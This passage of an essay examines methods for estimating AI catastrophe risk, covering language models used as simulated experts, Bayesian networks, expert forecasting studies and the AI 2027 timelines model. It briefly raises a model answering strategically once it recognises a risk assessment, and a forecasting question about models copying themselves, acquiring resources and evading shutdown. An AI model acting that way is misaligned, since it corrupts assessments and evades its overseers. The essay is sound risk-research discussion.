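The research they review gives some support for both reactions. Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit, a system in which a language model proposes probability distributions for a statistical model's parameters and human experts can add their knowledge in ordinary language. They tested it on well-defined prediction tasks such as medical classification, which are much easier to check than the effect of AI on a future cyberattack. Selby and colleagues found that language models can supply informative distributions, and that telling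 a model to answer as an expert helped. But different models gave inconsistent answers, and the answers were biased towards subjects well covered in the training data. On cyber risk specifically, Quarks and colleagues obtained estimates that were internally coherent and moved in plausible directions, but did not show that they were accurate.

A panel of simulated experts can also look more diverse than it is. Suppose a modeller asks one language model to answer as ten different specialists. The model's underlying estimate of a probability is wrong by 0.2, and each persona adds random variation of about 0.05. The ten answers will be close together, and their average will still be wrong by about 0.2. Using a single expert's estimates in each run, as SaferAI does, can't reveal the mistake, because all ten personas share it.

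Jackson and colleagues also raise the concern of "epistemic circularity", where the systems producing the estimates are built in the same way as the systems under assessment. A more capable model may recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment, which could make its answers biased or strategic. A modeller could reduce this danger by using an older model or one from another developer, especially if the model's answers have little effect on whether its developer may release a product.

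Changing the model does less to address the problem of shared training data. Language models learn from the same public literature that human modellers use, which may include Carlsmith's report, the reviews of it and Froolow's essay. If a model's answer draws on those estimates, adding it to a panel that already includes them counts them again. The overlap is also harder to trace than in the bowtie, where the notes at least list the source of each number.

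Jackson and colleagues suggest using simulated experts in the same structured procedures as human experts, such as Delphi, in which experts see each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Human experts can bring private knowledge to these discussions, such as what they saw while responding to a break-in. Copies of one language model start with the same knowledge, so discussion between them may produce agreement without adding evidence. A mixed panel of human and simulated experts would be more useful, particularly if the modeller checked whether the two groups' answers had the same correlations between steps. Simulated experts might match the human average for every step and still give the wrong probability for the whole attack if their answers lacked the correlations found in the human answers.

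## Do the arrows stand for causes or only for evidence?

A panel's answers can have exactly the right correlations between steps and still mislead anyone who wants to change the outcome. Correlations are enough to predict what will happen if nobody acts, but choosing a policy requires knowing what would happen if somebody did. Pearl treats that as a separate question. It concerns an intervention, which makes an event happen, rather than an observation that it happened. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm.

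Pearl writes do(W) for an intervention that sets the event W. W then no longer depends on its usual causes, so he calculates the intervention's effects by deleting every arrow pointing into W and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The calculation is right only if the remaining arrows stand for causes.

### A warning incident that lowers the risk

Suppose the probability that alignment is hard is 0.5. A warning incident, in which an AI system does serious but limited damage, has probability 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't. Incidents make people more careful, so if alignment is hard, catastrophe has probability 0.3 after an incident and 0.4 without one. If alignment isn't hard, the figures are 0.02 and 0.04. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 possible futures.

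| | Catastrophes with an incident | Catastrophes without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 90 of 300 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Alignment isn't hard | 1 of 50 (2%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
| All futures | 91 of 350 (26%) | 98 of 650 (15%) |

The risk is lower with an incident in each of the first two rows but higher in the bottom row, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Alignment is hard in 300 of the 350 futures with an incident, so an incident is evidence that alignment is hard, even though it helps people deal with the problem.

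Now suppose that somebody causes an incident in every future. This doesn't change how hard alignment is, so it is still hard in half of them:

Seeing an incident: 0.857 × 0.3 + 0.143 × 0.02 = 0.26

Causing an incident: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

The two calculations differ only in the weights. The first uses the probability that alignment is hard given an incident (300/350), and the second uses the original 0.5. If somebody prevented every incident, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22. Causing an incident therefore lowers the risk from 22% to 16%, even though the risk is higher when an incident is observed (26%) than when none is (15%).

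A modeller who overlooked difficulty might draw two events, with an arrow from incident to catastrophe and the probabilities from the bottom row. This network would predict catastrophes accurately. But anyone who read its arrow as a cause would conclude that preventing all incidents cuts the overall risk from 18.9% to 15.1%, when it would raise the risk to 22%.

The difficulty of alignment is a common cause, like the shared capability behind the steps of a cyberattack, and we could never identify it from data on incidents and catastrophes alone. It doesn't have to be a strong cause for an incident to be evidence that catastrophe is more likely. With the other numbers unchanged, incidents only need to be slightly more than twice as likely when alignment is hard.

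The 16% figure also depends on the assumption that a deliberate incident has the same effect as an accidental one. If people found out that somebody had staged the incident, they might not become more careful.

### The adversarial collaboration

Forecasters face the same ambiguity when asked how likely a catastrophe is if some earlier event happens. The largest set of such forecasts discussed here comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the design and results.

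Half of the participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other half were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject and were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and held calls in pairs, in which each person summarised the other's view. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, but they hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts attributed this to policy responses outside the study.

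The main task was to find "cruxes", events that would become known by 2030 and would change people's beliefs about catastrophe. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the researchers turned roughly 11 into questions for ten-minute forecasts, allowing about an hour for the most promising ones. This produced 33 quick questions and four longer ones, including one about economic growth that runs to 2070.

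For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen. They discarded 13 of the 647 sets of answers, six because the numbers contradicted each other and seven because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how much a participant expects the answer to improve her forecast of catastrophe, measured on a logarithmic scale. They express it as a percentage of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best question for each participant typically scored 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

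This measure is what information theorists call mutual information. It is symmetric, meaning the event gives as much information about the catastrophe as the catastrophe gives about the event, so it can't show which way an arrow points or whether there should be an arrow between them. The incident in the worked example would score 1.8%, close to the concerned group's top questions, whose median scores were between 1.4% and 2.4%. It would get the same score if incidents accompanied higher risk without affecting it, as long as the 26% and 15% stayed the same.

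### How much did the cruxes explain?

The question expected to produce the most agreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. They expect the answer to reduce the gap between the two from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

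The 5% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which they seem to have applied to the gap in percentage points. The gap would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no. With a combined probability of 22% for a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, so the reduction is closer to 1 point than 1.2.

That reduction also depends entirely on the 22%, a compromise between the sceptic's 15% and the concerned participant's 31.5%. At 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because the concerned participant cannot coherently expect to change her mind in a particular direction. The gap shrinks because using 22% means assuming that she overestimates the chance of a yes. For the same reason, a question about good news can widen the gap. If she expects good news that the sceptic thinks unlikely, the compromise makes disappointment more likely than she thinks.

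A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% also can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise her estimate above 1%.

Even an event that both the concerned group and the sceptics thought unlikely might leave almost all of their disagreement in place. One question asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the sceptics' was 20%. If the groups responded as they said they would, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe would be 20% after a yes and 24% after a no, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

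The arrows may stand only for evidence. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet several had lowered their forecasts during the study because governments were paying more attention to AI. The percentages for different cruxes also can't simply be added up, because some cruxes overlap and nobody asked participants how they would respond to several of the events together.

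### What the forecasters were conditioning on

Rosenberg and colleagues recognise that a forecaster could answer their question by considering only the event's effect on the risk, or by also considering what the event would reveal about the world in 2030. They believe most participants did the latter, and conclude that the forecasts mostly can't show whether an event would itself be good or bad.

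The clearest example is the question with the highest value of information for the concerned group among those resolving by 2030. It was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would put the probability of catastrophe at 6% if this happened and 32% if it didn't. If the link were causal, paying three researchers to announce lower numbers would reduce the risk. Participants presumably meant that the researchers would have a good reason, such as progress on alignment. The sceptics' top question was, similarly, whether superforecasters would become more worried.

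Evidence and effects are harder to separate in other questions. If the United States adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, the concerned group's median would be 18%, compared with 28% if it didn't. The policies themselves might reduce the risk. But their adoption could also be a sign that AI had become alarming, in which case the ten-point difference understates their benefit. Or it could be a sign of a competent government that would have handled AI well anyway, in which case the difference overstates their benefit.

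The METR question divided even the concerned group. One participant, alias Ume, would lower their forecast from 60% to 3% if the evaluators found the dangerous abilities. Ume thought that people would be unlikely to test a powerful system so openly, and that a system that showed such abilities without doing harm would probably be aligned. Another participant, Riley, expected the finding to prompt a better policy response but also to mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and didn't know which would matter more. A funder deciding whether to pay for more evaluations needs to know about the policy response, because more testing could reveal the abilities earlier but wouldn't make the systems more capable.

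Participants also disagreed about what economic growth of more than 15% in a single year would mean. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would be higher if it happened, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Vincent put the risk at 60% if it happened and 14% if it didn't, reasoning that AI that could transform the economy would have much in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella put the risk at 1% with such growth and 20% without it, partly because the question excluded production by AI outside human control. She therefore took the growth to show that people had learned to control powerful systems.

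The question most like the worked example was about "escalating warning shots", defined as an AI-caused event with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by one with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In forecasts that took about an hour, the figures were 17% and 23%. The reversal looks like the one between seeing an incident and causing one, and perhaps some participants started to think more about society's response. But individual answers in the longer exercise varied so widely, with one person at 90% and another at 6%, that the change in the median is weak evidence that participants shared any reasoning.

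### Trees of questions and chains of reasons

Considering cruxes separately leaves out how the answer to one affects the importance of the next. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions, with AI risk as the test case. Such a tree can represent combinations of answers that the adversarial collaboration never asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute presents the method as a way to generate valuable questions. The adversarial collaboration considered some cruxes that experts had proposed for the trees.

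Choosing questions because they are informative doesn't make the branches causal. It may even favour leaving out the common causes that a policymaker needs. A forecasting question needs an answer that someone can check by a certain date. Someone can check whether a warning incident has happened by 2030, but probably not whether alignment is fundamentally hard. A tree of good forecasting questions could therefore include the incident and the catastrophe but leave out their common cause, the difficulty of alignment. Its forecasts could still be excellent, but the tree would have the same defect as the network with two events.

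*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the adversarial collaboration. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does separate forecasts from causal claims. It used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and to label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. It defines a forecast as a belief about a future state of the world, and a causal claim as a belief about how one state leads to another.

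On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers and found contradictory conclusions in 82% of them. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. He also made a causal claim about a safeguard, that these assistants would block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Someone could accept the forecast and reject the causal claim, but a single conditional probability would not show this.

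One weakness of the extraction is that speakers left about a third of the causal premises unstated, and the language models filled them in by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent. Koçak and colleagues also don't judge which premises are true, so their method can find the arrow that two people disagree about but can't establish whether it exists.

### When a forecast is enough

A model meant only for forecasting doesn't need causal arrows, so the MTAIR team's decision not to claim causation for every arrow in their map is legitimate. An insurer setting aside reserves, or a person deciding how much to save for old age, wants the probability of catastrophe given what has happened so far. Their decisions won't affect that probability, so they don't need to know whether an incident causes the risk or only reveals it. Demanding a causal justification for every link would also force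 a modeller to discard useful evidence, such as experts' changes of mind.

The defence holds only while the events keep arising in the same way. Suppose that developers begin to conceal half of all incidents, and that a concealed incident prompts no extra care. In the worked example, the risk given no *known* incident then rises from 15% to 19%, because alignment is hard in a larger share of the futures with no known incident. A forecaster who kept using 15% would underestimate the risk. Such concealment is especially likely if a regulator starts to penalise developers for incidents.

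Ranking safeguards requires causal arrows from the start, which is easy to forget when a model multiplies steps along a single pathway. In Carlsmith's model, a safeguard that halves the 65% probability of a trillion dollars of damage halves the total risk of 5.1% only if the probability of disempowerment given damage stays at 40%. If the safeguard prevents only failures that wouldn't have led to disempowerment, the damage still occurs in 32.5% of the relevant futures, including all those that lead to disempowerment. The probability of disempowerment given damage then doubles to 80%, and the total risk is still 5.1%. Carlsmith's 40% is a reasonable input for a forecast, but it may change when someone intervenes on the previous step.

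A safeguard can also fail because the harm can happen another way. Convergence Analysis, a research group, draws causal diagrams of paths to existential catastrophe and attaches each safeguard to the step it targets. One path runs from developing dangerous information, such as how to make a new pathogen, to spreading it, and then to somebody using it. Limits on publication target the spreading. They don't help if the scientists who made the pathogen release it themselves, so the diagram also has a path straight from development to use. Suppose that in some model, dangerous information spreads before 80% of catastrophes. Stopping the spread would prevent all of those only if none of the people responsible could have caused them without it. If half of those catastrophes could have been caused without it, stopping the spread would prevent only 40% of all catastrophes.

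Estimates of uplift are also causal. They compare the damage attackers do with AI to the damage the same attackers would do without it. Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't would be easier, but if skilled groups adopt AI first, their skill would account for some of the difference.

Forecasters could give both kinds of probability if researchers asked for them separately. Researchers could first ask a forecaster how likely she would think a catastrophe was if she learned that the United States had adopted a set of AI policies, and if she learned that it had not. They could then ask her to imagine a vote so close that chance decided it, and to estimate the risk if the policies passed by one vote and if they failed by one. The political background is nearly the same in both close votes, so most of the difference between those two estimates should be the effect of the policies.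 If she answered 18% for adoption and 28% for no adoption, but 25% and 28% for the close votes, she would be attributing only three of the ten percentage points to the policies themselves. These answers would still be judgments, and a trial that assigned a safeguard at random would give better evidence where one is possible.

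## What changes when events can come in any order or feed back on each other?

A policy passed in 2030 might prevent a catastrophe that the same policy would come too late to stop if it passed in 2050. Carlsmith's model can't represent this difference because its six probabilities have no dates apart from the 2070 deadline. For the same reason, nobody can use it to work out whether researchers would solve alignment before or after a misaligned system caused damage.

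Comparing typical dates doesn't settle the question either. Suppose an AI catastrophe, if nothing prevents it, would come in 2040, 2055 or 2070 with equal odds, and researchers would solve alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075 with equal odds. Going by the middle dates, the solution comes five years too late. But if the dates are independent, the solution comes first in three of the nine equally likely combinations, which removes a third of the risk. If both dates instead depend on the pace of AI research, so that both are early, both are in the middle or both are late, the solution always comes five years too late to prevent the catastrophe.

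### Froolow's race model

In 2023 Froolow, the health economist who had pooled survey answers in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, turned Carlsmith's steps into a model that ends as soon as one of three outcomes occurs. One is a catastrophe caused by an AI system outside human control. Another is a solution to alignment so complete that this risk falls to zero. The third is any other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact, permanent totalitarian rule or the deliberate misuse of AI.

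Most of the inputs came from Froolow's 2022 survey of the AI risk community. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for alignment was 2060. Froolow assumed that somebody would invent advanced AI by 2070, and took the risks of pandemics and totalitarian rule from published estimates. The model draws the dates at random from the respondents' answers but fixes the probability of each step at the survey's average, so that only the new structure can change the result. Over thousands of simulated races, the risk of an AI catastrophe was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in the version without dates.

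That is a fall of about a third. One sentence in the essay calls it a 30% *increase*, but this is clearly a mistake, since the figures and the rest of the essay show a reduction.

Total risk fell by less than a third because, as Froolow acknowledges, some of the probability moved from AI catastrophe to nuclear war and other disasters. For example, a pandemic that destroys the world in 2045 rules out an AI catastrophe in 2055 without making the world any safer.

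The model may also double-count the chance that alignment is solved. Froolow meant the alignment step in Carlsmith's sequence to cover only the possibility that alignment is easy enough that nobody has to work on it. The race then adds the possibility that it is hard but researchers solve it in time. Respondents may well have considered both possibilities when they estimated the original step's probability. If so, the 9.8% already allowed for a timely solution, and the race deducts for it again.

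The result also depends on the correlation between the dates of alignment and catastrophe. Froolow appears to have drawn each date separately, as in the earlier essay. Only about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, so if the simulation had kept each person's two dates together, alignment would have prevented roughly 20% of AI catastrophes. That would have lowered the risk from 9.8% to 7.8%, before accounting for unrelated disasters.

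Froolow tested the model by changing the date on which advanced AI arrives. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of AI catastrophe, and each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Froolow had little confidence in that figure. Delay also halves the risk in the example with nine combinations. Moving all three catastrophe dates back 15 years raises the number of combinations in which alignment comes first from three to six. But this assumes that alignment research stays on schedule without advanced AI to study. If the delay also pushes the three alignment dates back 15 years, the risk doesn't change.

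Froolow lists several ways in which the race model is worse than Carlsmith's:

- Money or expertise might limit alignment research more than time does.
- Researchers might solve alignment in several stages, but the model treats it as a single event.
- Governments might respond to the danger by changing how much they spend on alignment. Neither model handles this well, but Carlsmith's makes no claims about dates that the response could falsify.
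- The race model is much more complicated.

Froolow still thinks the extra complexity is worthwhile when the question has a deadline. That seems right, though the 6.7% is better evidence that order matters than of how large the effect is.

### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

In Froolow's model, the competing outcomes don't influence each other until one of them occurs. Real developers, however, watch their rivals the whole time. Suppose each of two developers skips a safety test with probability 0.9 if the other skips it, and with probability 0.1 if the other doesn't. A natural causal diagram has an arrow from each developer's decision to the other's.

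The network usually multiplies together each event's probability given its parents. With arrows both ways, that product is 0.81 for both developers skipping the test, 0.81 for neither skipping it, and 0.01 for each of the two cases where only one does. These add up to 1.64, so they can't be the probabilities of the four cases. Rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't help, because a developer whose rival skips the test would then skip it 99% of the time instead of 90%.

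The modeller could keep only the arrow from the first developer to the second. If the first has an even chance of skipping the test, this network correctly predicts that the two will do the same thing 90% of the time. But it also implies that a regulator who made the second developer run the test would have no effect on the first, so the loop matters most to anyone who wants to intervene.

Defenders who adapt create the same difficulty. In the Berkeley group's phishing example, good detection makes a large increase in phishing less likely. But companies also buy better detection because phishing has increased, and the network can't include an arrow from phishing back to detection. Jackson and colleagues write that current methods can't accommodate the dynamic interactions between the many variables involved in AI risk, and that standard cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers with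 fairly stable characteristics.

Assessing a risk can also change it, which Grossi calls reflexivity. He suggests that accidents such as Chernobyl discouraged nuclear research so much that the world still relies on older and less safe reactors. Similarly, a warning incident involving AI could lead to an attempted ban and a loss of research funding. A powerful system could still emerge, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods of overseeing it would be out of date.

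Part of Grossi's example can be modelled without a feedback loop. In the survival stories model, a ban either succeeds or fails, so the model doesn't distinguish a failed ban from one that nobody attempted. Adding "no attempt" as a third outcome would fix that. Suppose there is no technical plateau, alignment has a 50% chance of success, and oversight has a 50% chance if nobody attempts a ban but only 30% if an attempt has failed. The risk without an attempt is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. With an attempt that has a 20% chance of success, the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28%. On these numbers, attempting a ban lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above about 29%.

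### Restoring the loop one step at a time

A network can represent mutual influence if the modeller makes a copy of every event for each period and draws the arrows from one period to the next. With two developers, for example, each one's behaviour this year influences the other's next year. Every arrow points forwards in time, so the network has no loops.

If both developers run the test at the start, each has a 10% chance of skipping it after one year, 18% after two and 45% after ten. An expert who considers only the first year would miss most of the effect of competition.

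Adding time steps to a network increases the number of probabilities it needs. For example, a network might have four yes-or-no events: whether each of two developers skips its tests, whether defences are strong, and whether the public is alarmed. If each event can depend on all four in the previous year, the network needs 64 probabilities for the yearly change, plus those for the first year. Without time steps, it needs at most 15. The 64 are enough only if the same probabilities apply every year. If they differ each year, ten yearly steps need 640. The length of the step is another assumption, since a yearly network can't represent rivals who respond to each other within weeks.

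Simulations can reduce the number of parameters by using equations in place of tables. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) represents the feedback between AI and AI research with eight parameters. As software improves, AI can do a larger share *f* of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. The resulting research improves the software further:

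rate of software improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. When AI does 99% of the tasks (f = 0.99), dividing by 1 − f multiplies effective human labour by 100. But α is low, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in METR's ranges, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.6 to 5 if computing power and software stay the same. The strength of the loop therefore depends on α, and METR calls its parameter values educated guesses.

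### The growth curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in time horizons. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his colleague Nikola thought 1.5 months would be enough.

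The forecasters gave a 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, meaning one that rises faster than an exponential. The first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), an audit by a computational physicist who writes under that name, showed what this implies. The doubling times form a geometric series, and even infinitely many of them take only

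4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

The forecast would still have accelerated without the superexponential curve. The model includes a separate assumption that better AI speeds up AI research. This feedback applies to every curve, so even the case labelled "exponential" rises faster than an exponential.

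Titotal then drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Each curve fits the past data if one accepts a plausible argument for ignoring some of the points.

| Assumed growth of time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
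| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | Never | Never |

The table also shows that the choice of curve can make another disagreement matter much less. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Nikola's, which adds about four years on the long-run exponential but only about six months on the forecasters' superexponential curve.

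The audit found a different problem in the more complex version of the model, which the forecasters preferred. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human score. But the simulation didn't use that curve; it used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the write-up did list the forecasters' dates. Even so, a reader would have drawn an arrow from the fitted curve to the result that didn't exist in the code.

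### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded a bug in the feedback between AI and AI research. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 in 2025 and, on Lifland's estimate, would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those two points, the code set the multiplier to 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had intended to apply the geometric mean only to the part of each multiplier above 1, which gives 1.87.

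Titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022 the model gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that the AI tools of the time slowed research down. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, together with a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version of the model with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

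The forecasters kept the superexponential curve. They argue that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which no exponential can reach in a finite time. They also think long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so a system that can handle a 1,000-year project needs to learn little more to handle a 2,000-year one.

The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible and the horizon measures AI against people. But it shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point, whereas in the model it bends from the start. Lifland's intuition was that the bend becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks or months. He also estimated the difficulty of different doublings without seeing what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last between hours and weeks, and 30%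 less between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he had found no better curve that was equally simple. Using 7% instead of 10% throughout would make the horizon infinite after 64 months instead of 45.

AI Futures Project had a good answer to the 15-nanosecond test. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Extending the original curve backwards to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years and puts the infinite horizon about 163 years away. But this means the starting horizon and doubling time depend on each other, so anyone who changes one in the model has to remember to change the other.

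The two sides also disagree about how closely a forecast should match past data. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve fits the past better and the exponential fits it worse, but the forecasters admit that the good fit was partly luck because they hadn't checked it before publishing. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's demands for a close fit go too far in several places, which is reasonable given how short and noisy the record is. But if the data can't show which curve is right, they can't support a 45% probability for one of them. The forecasters accept that their case rests mainly on the conceptual arguments.

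### What the later models changed

In December 2025 the group released a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old model, with median parameters and superexponential growth, had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding, partly because improvements get harder to find | About 2 years |
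| Research also needs computing power for experiments | About 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, are changes to how the feedback loop works. In the old model, the forecasters had assumed without realising it that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever.

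The growth curve still matters a great deal. METR reports that one of the new model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the arrival of an "automated coder" (one that can replace a company's entire coding staff) from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't use time horizons, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. METR takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold in a simpler model. But METR based its model on the larger one, so the agreement doesn't test the assumptions they share.

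AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Lifland's median for an automated coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

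Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate the date without time horizons, because disagreement about the growth curve could lead to such different predictions. One extrapolates companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. If the part above 1 keeps doubling at that rate, uplift will reach 20 in about 21 months. This threshold is much less uncertain than the one for time horizons, and the curve doesn't have to reach infinity.

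All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the parameters for each and all three feed into the same model of computing power and research. The forecasters acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. This leaves one feedback loop out of the model, since a government alarmed by a short timeline might act to lengthen it. Leaving it out makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but anyone who wants to know when an automated coder will actually arrive would also need to estimate the chance and length of a slowdown.

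## Which checks can be run on the model itself?

An auditor can run many checks on a model without new data about AI. For example, one reader learned something about the *AI 2027* model by setting its starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds. Coherence tests can reveal contradictions between a model's numbers, and other checks can reveal faults in its events and arrows.

### Seven kinds of validity

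Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) address this problem in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*. They had used the judgment of customs managers and operational staff to build a network that models how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports, but had no complete dataset to test it against. Modellers in this position usually ask the experts whether they agree with the network. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider that necessary but not sufficient, because experts rarely disagree with their own judgment. They therefore borrowed seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, which measures things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

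| Kind of validity | What an auditor asks | Airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Where does the model fit in existing research? | Research on terminals, way-finding and security |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Baggage delivery affects the time people spend collecting baggage |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant factors and links, and no others? | Every factor that regulators consider important |
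| Concurrent | Do parts of it match parts of related models? | The same airport's model of customer satisfaction |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Students' progress through school |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system would? | With no passengers, it is certain that nobody gets processed |

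They recommend asking these questions separately about the structure, the numbers, and the states that each event can take. For example, a node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" has no state for exactly twelve people. They don't expect a model to pass or fail outright, since confidence builds over many tests. The paper proposes the tests but doesn't report how the airport network performed on them.

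Convergent validity is hard to establish for catastrophe models because similar models often have a common source. The Analytica model, for example, closely resembles Carlsmith's only because its builders started from his six premises.

The airport example for predictive validity is an extreme conditions test, in which the auditor chooses inputs that make the right answer obvious. Such tests work well on catastrophe models. If all six threats in the 2026 bowtie model are certain and every barrier is certain to fail, the probability of losing control should be 100%. The model instead adds up its six lines and gives 600%, which exposes the assumption that the threats don't overlap. In Carlsmith's model, setting the incentives premise to zero reduces the total risk to zero, although somebody might still build a dangerous system out of curiosity. In the survival stories model, setting all four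 layers to zero makes destruction certain, although rival AI systems might keep each other in check.

### Asking experts about the missing arrows

Every missing arrow implies that two events are independent, at least when certain other events are known. The rule for finding these independences is called d-separation. It can be explained with three events, X, M and Y, where M lies between the other two.

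| Arrows | If M is unknown | If M is known |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | X and Y are related | X and Y are independent |
| X ← M → Y | X and Y are related | X and Y are independent |
| X → M ← Y | X and Y are independent | X and Y are related |

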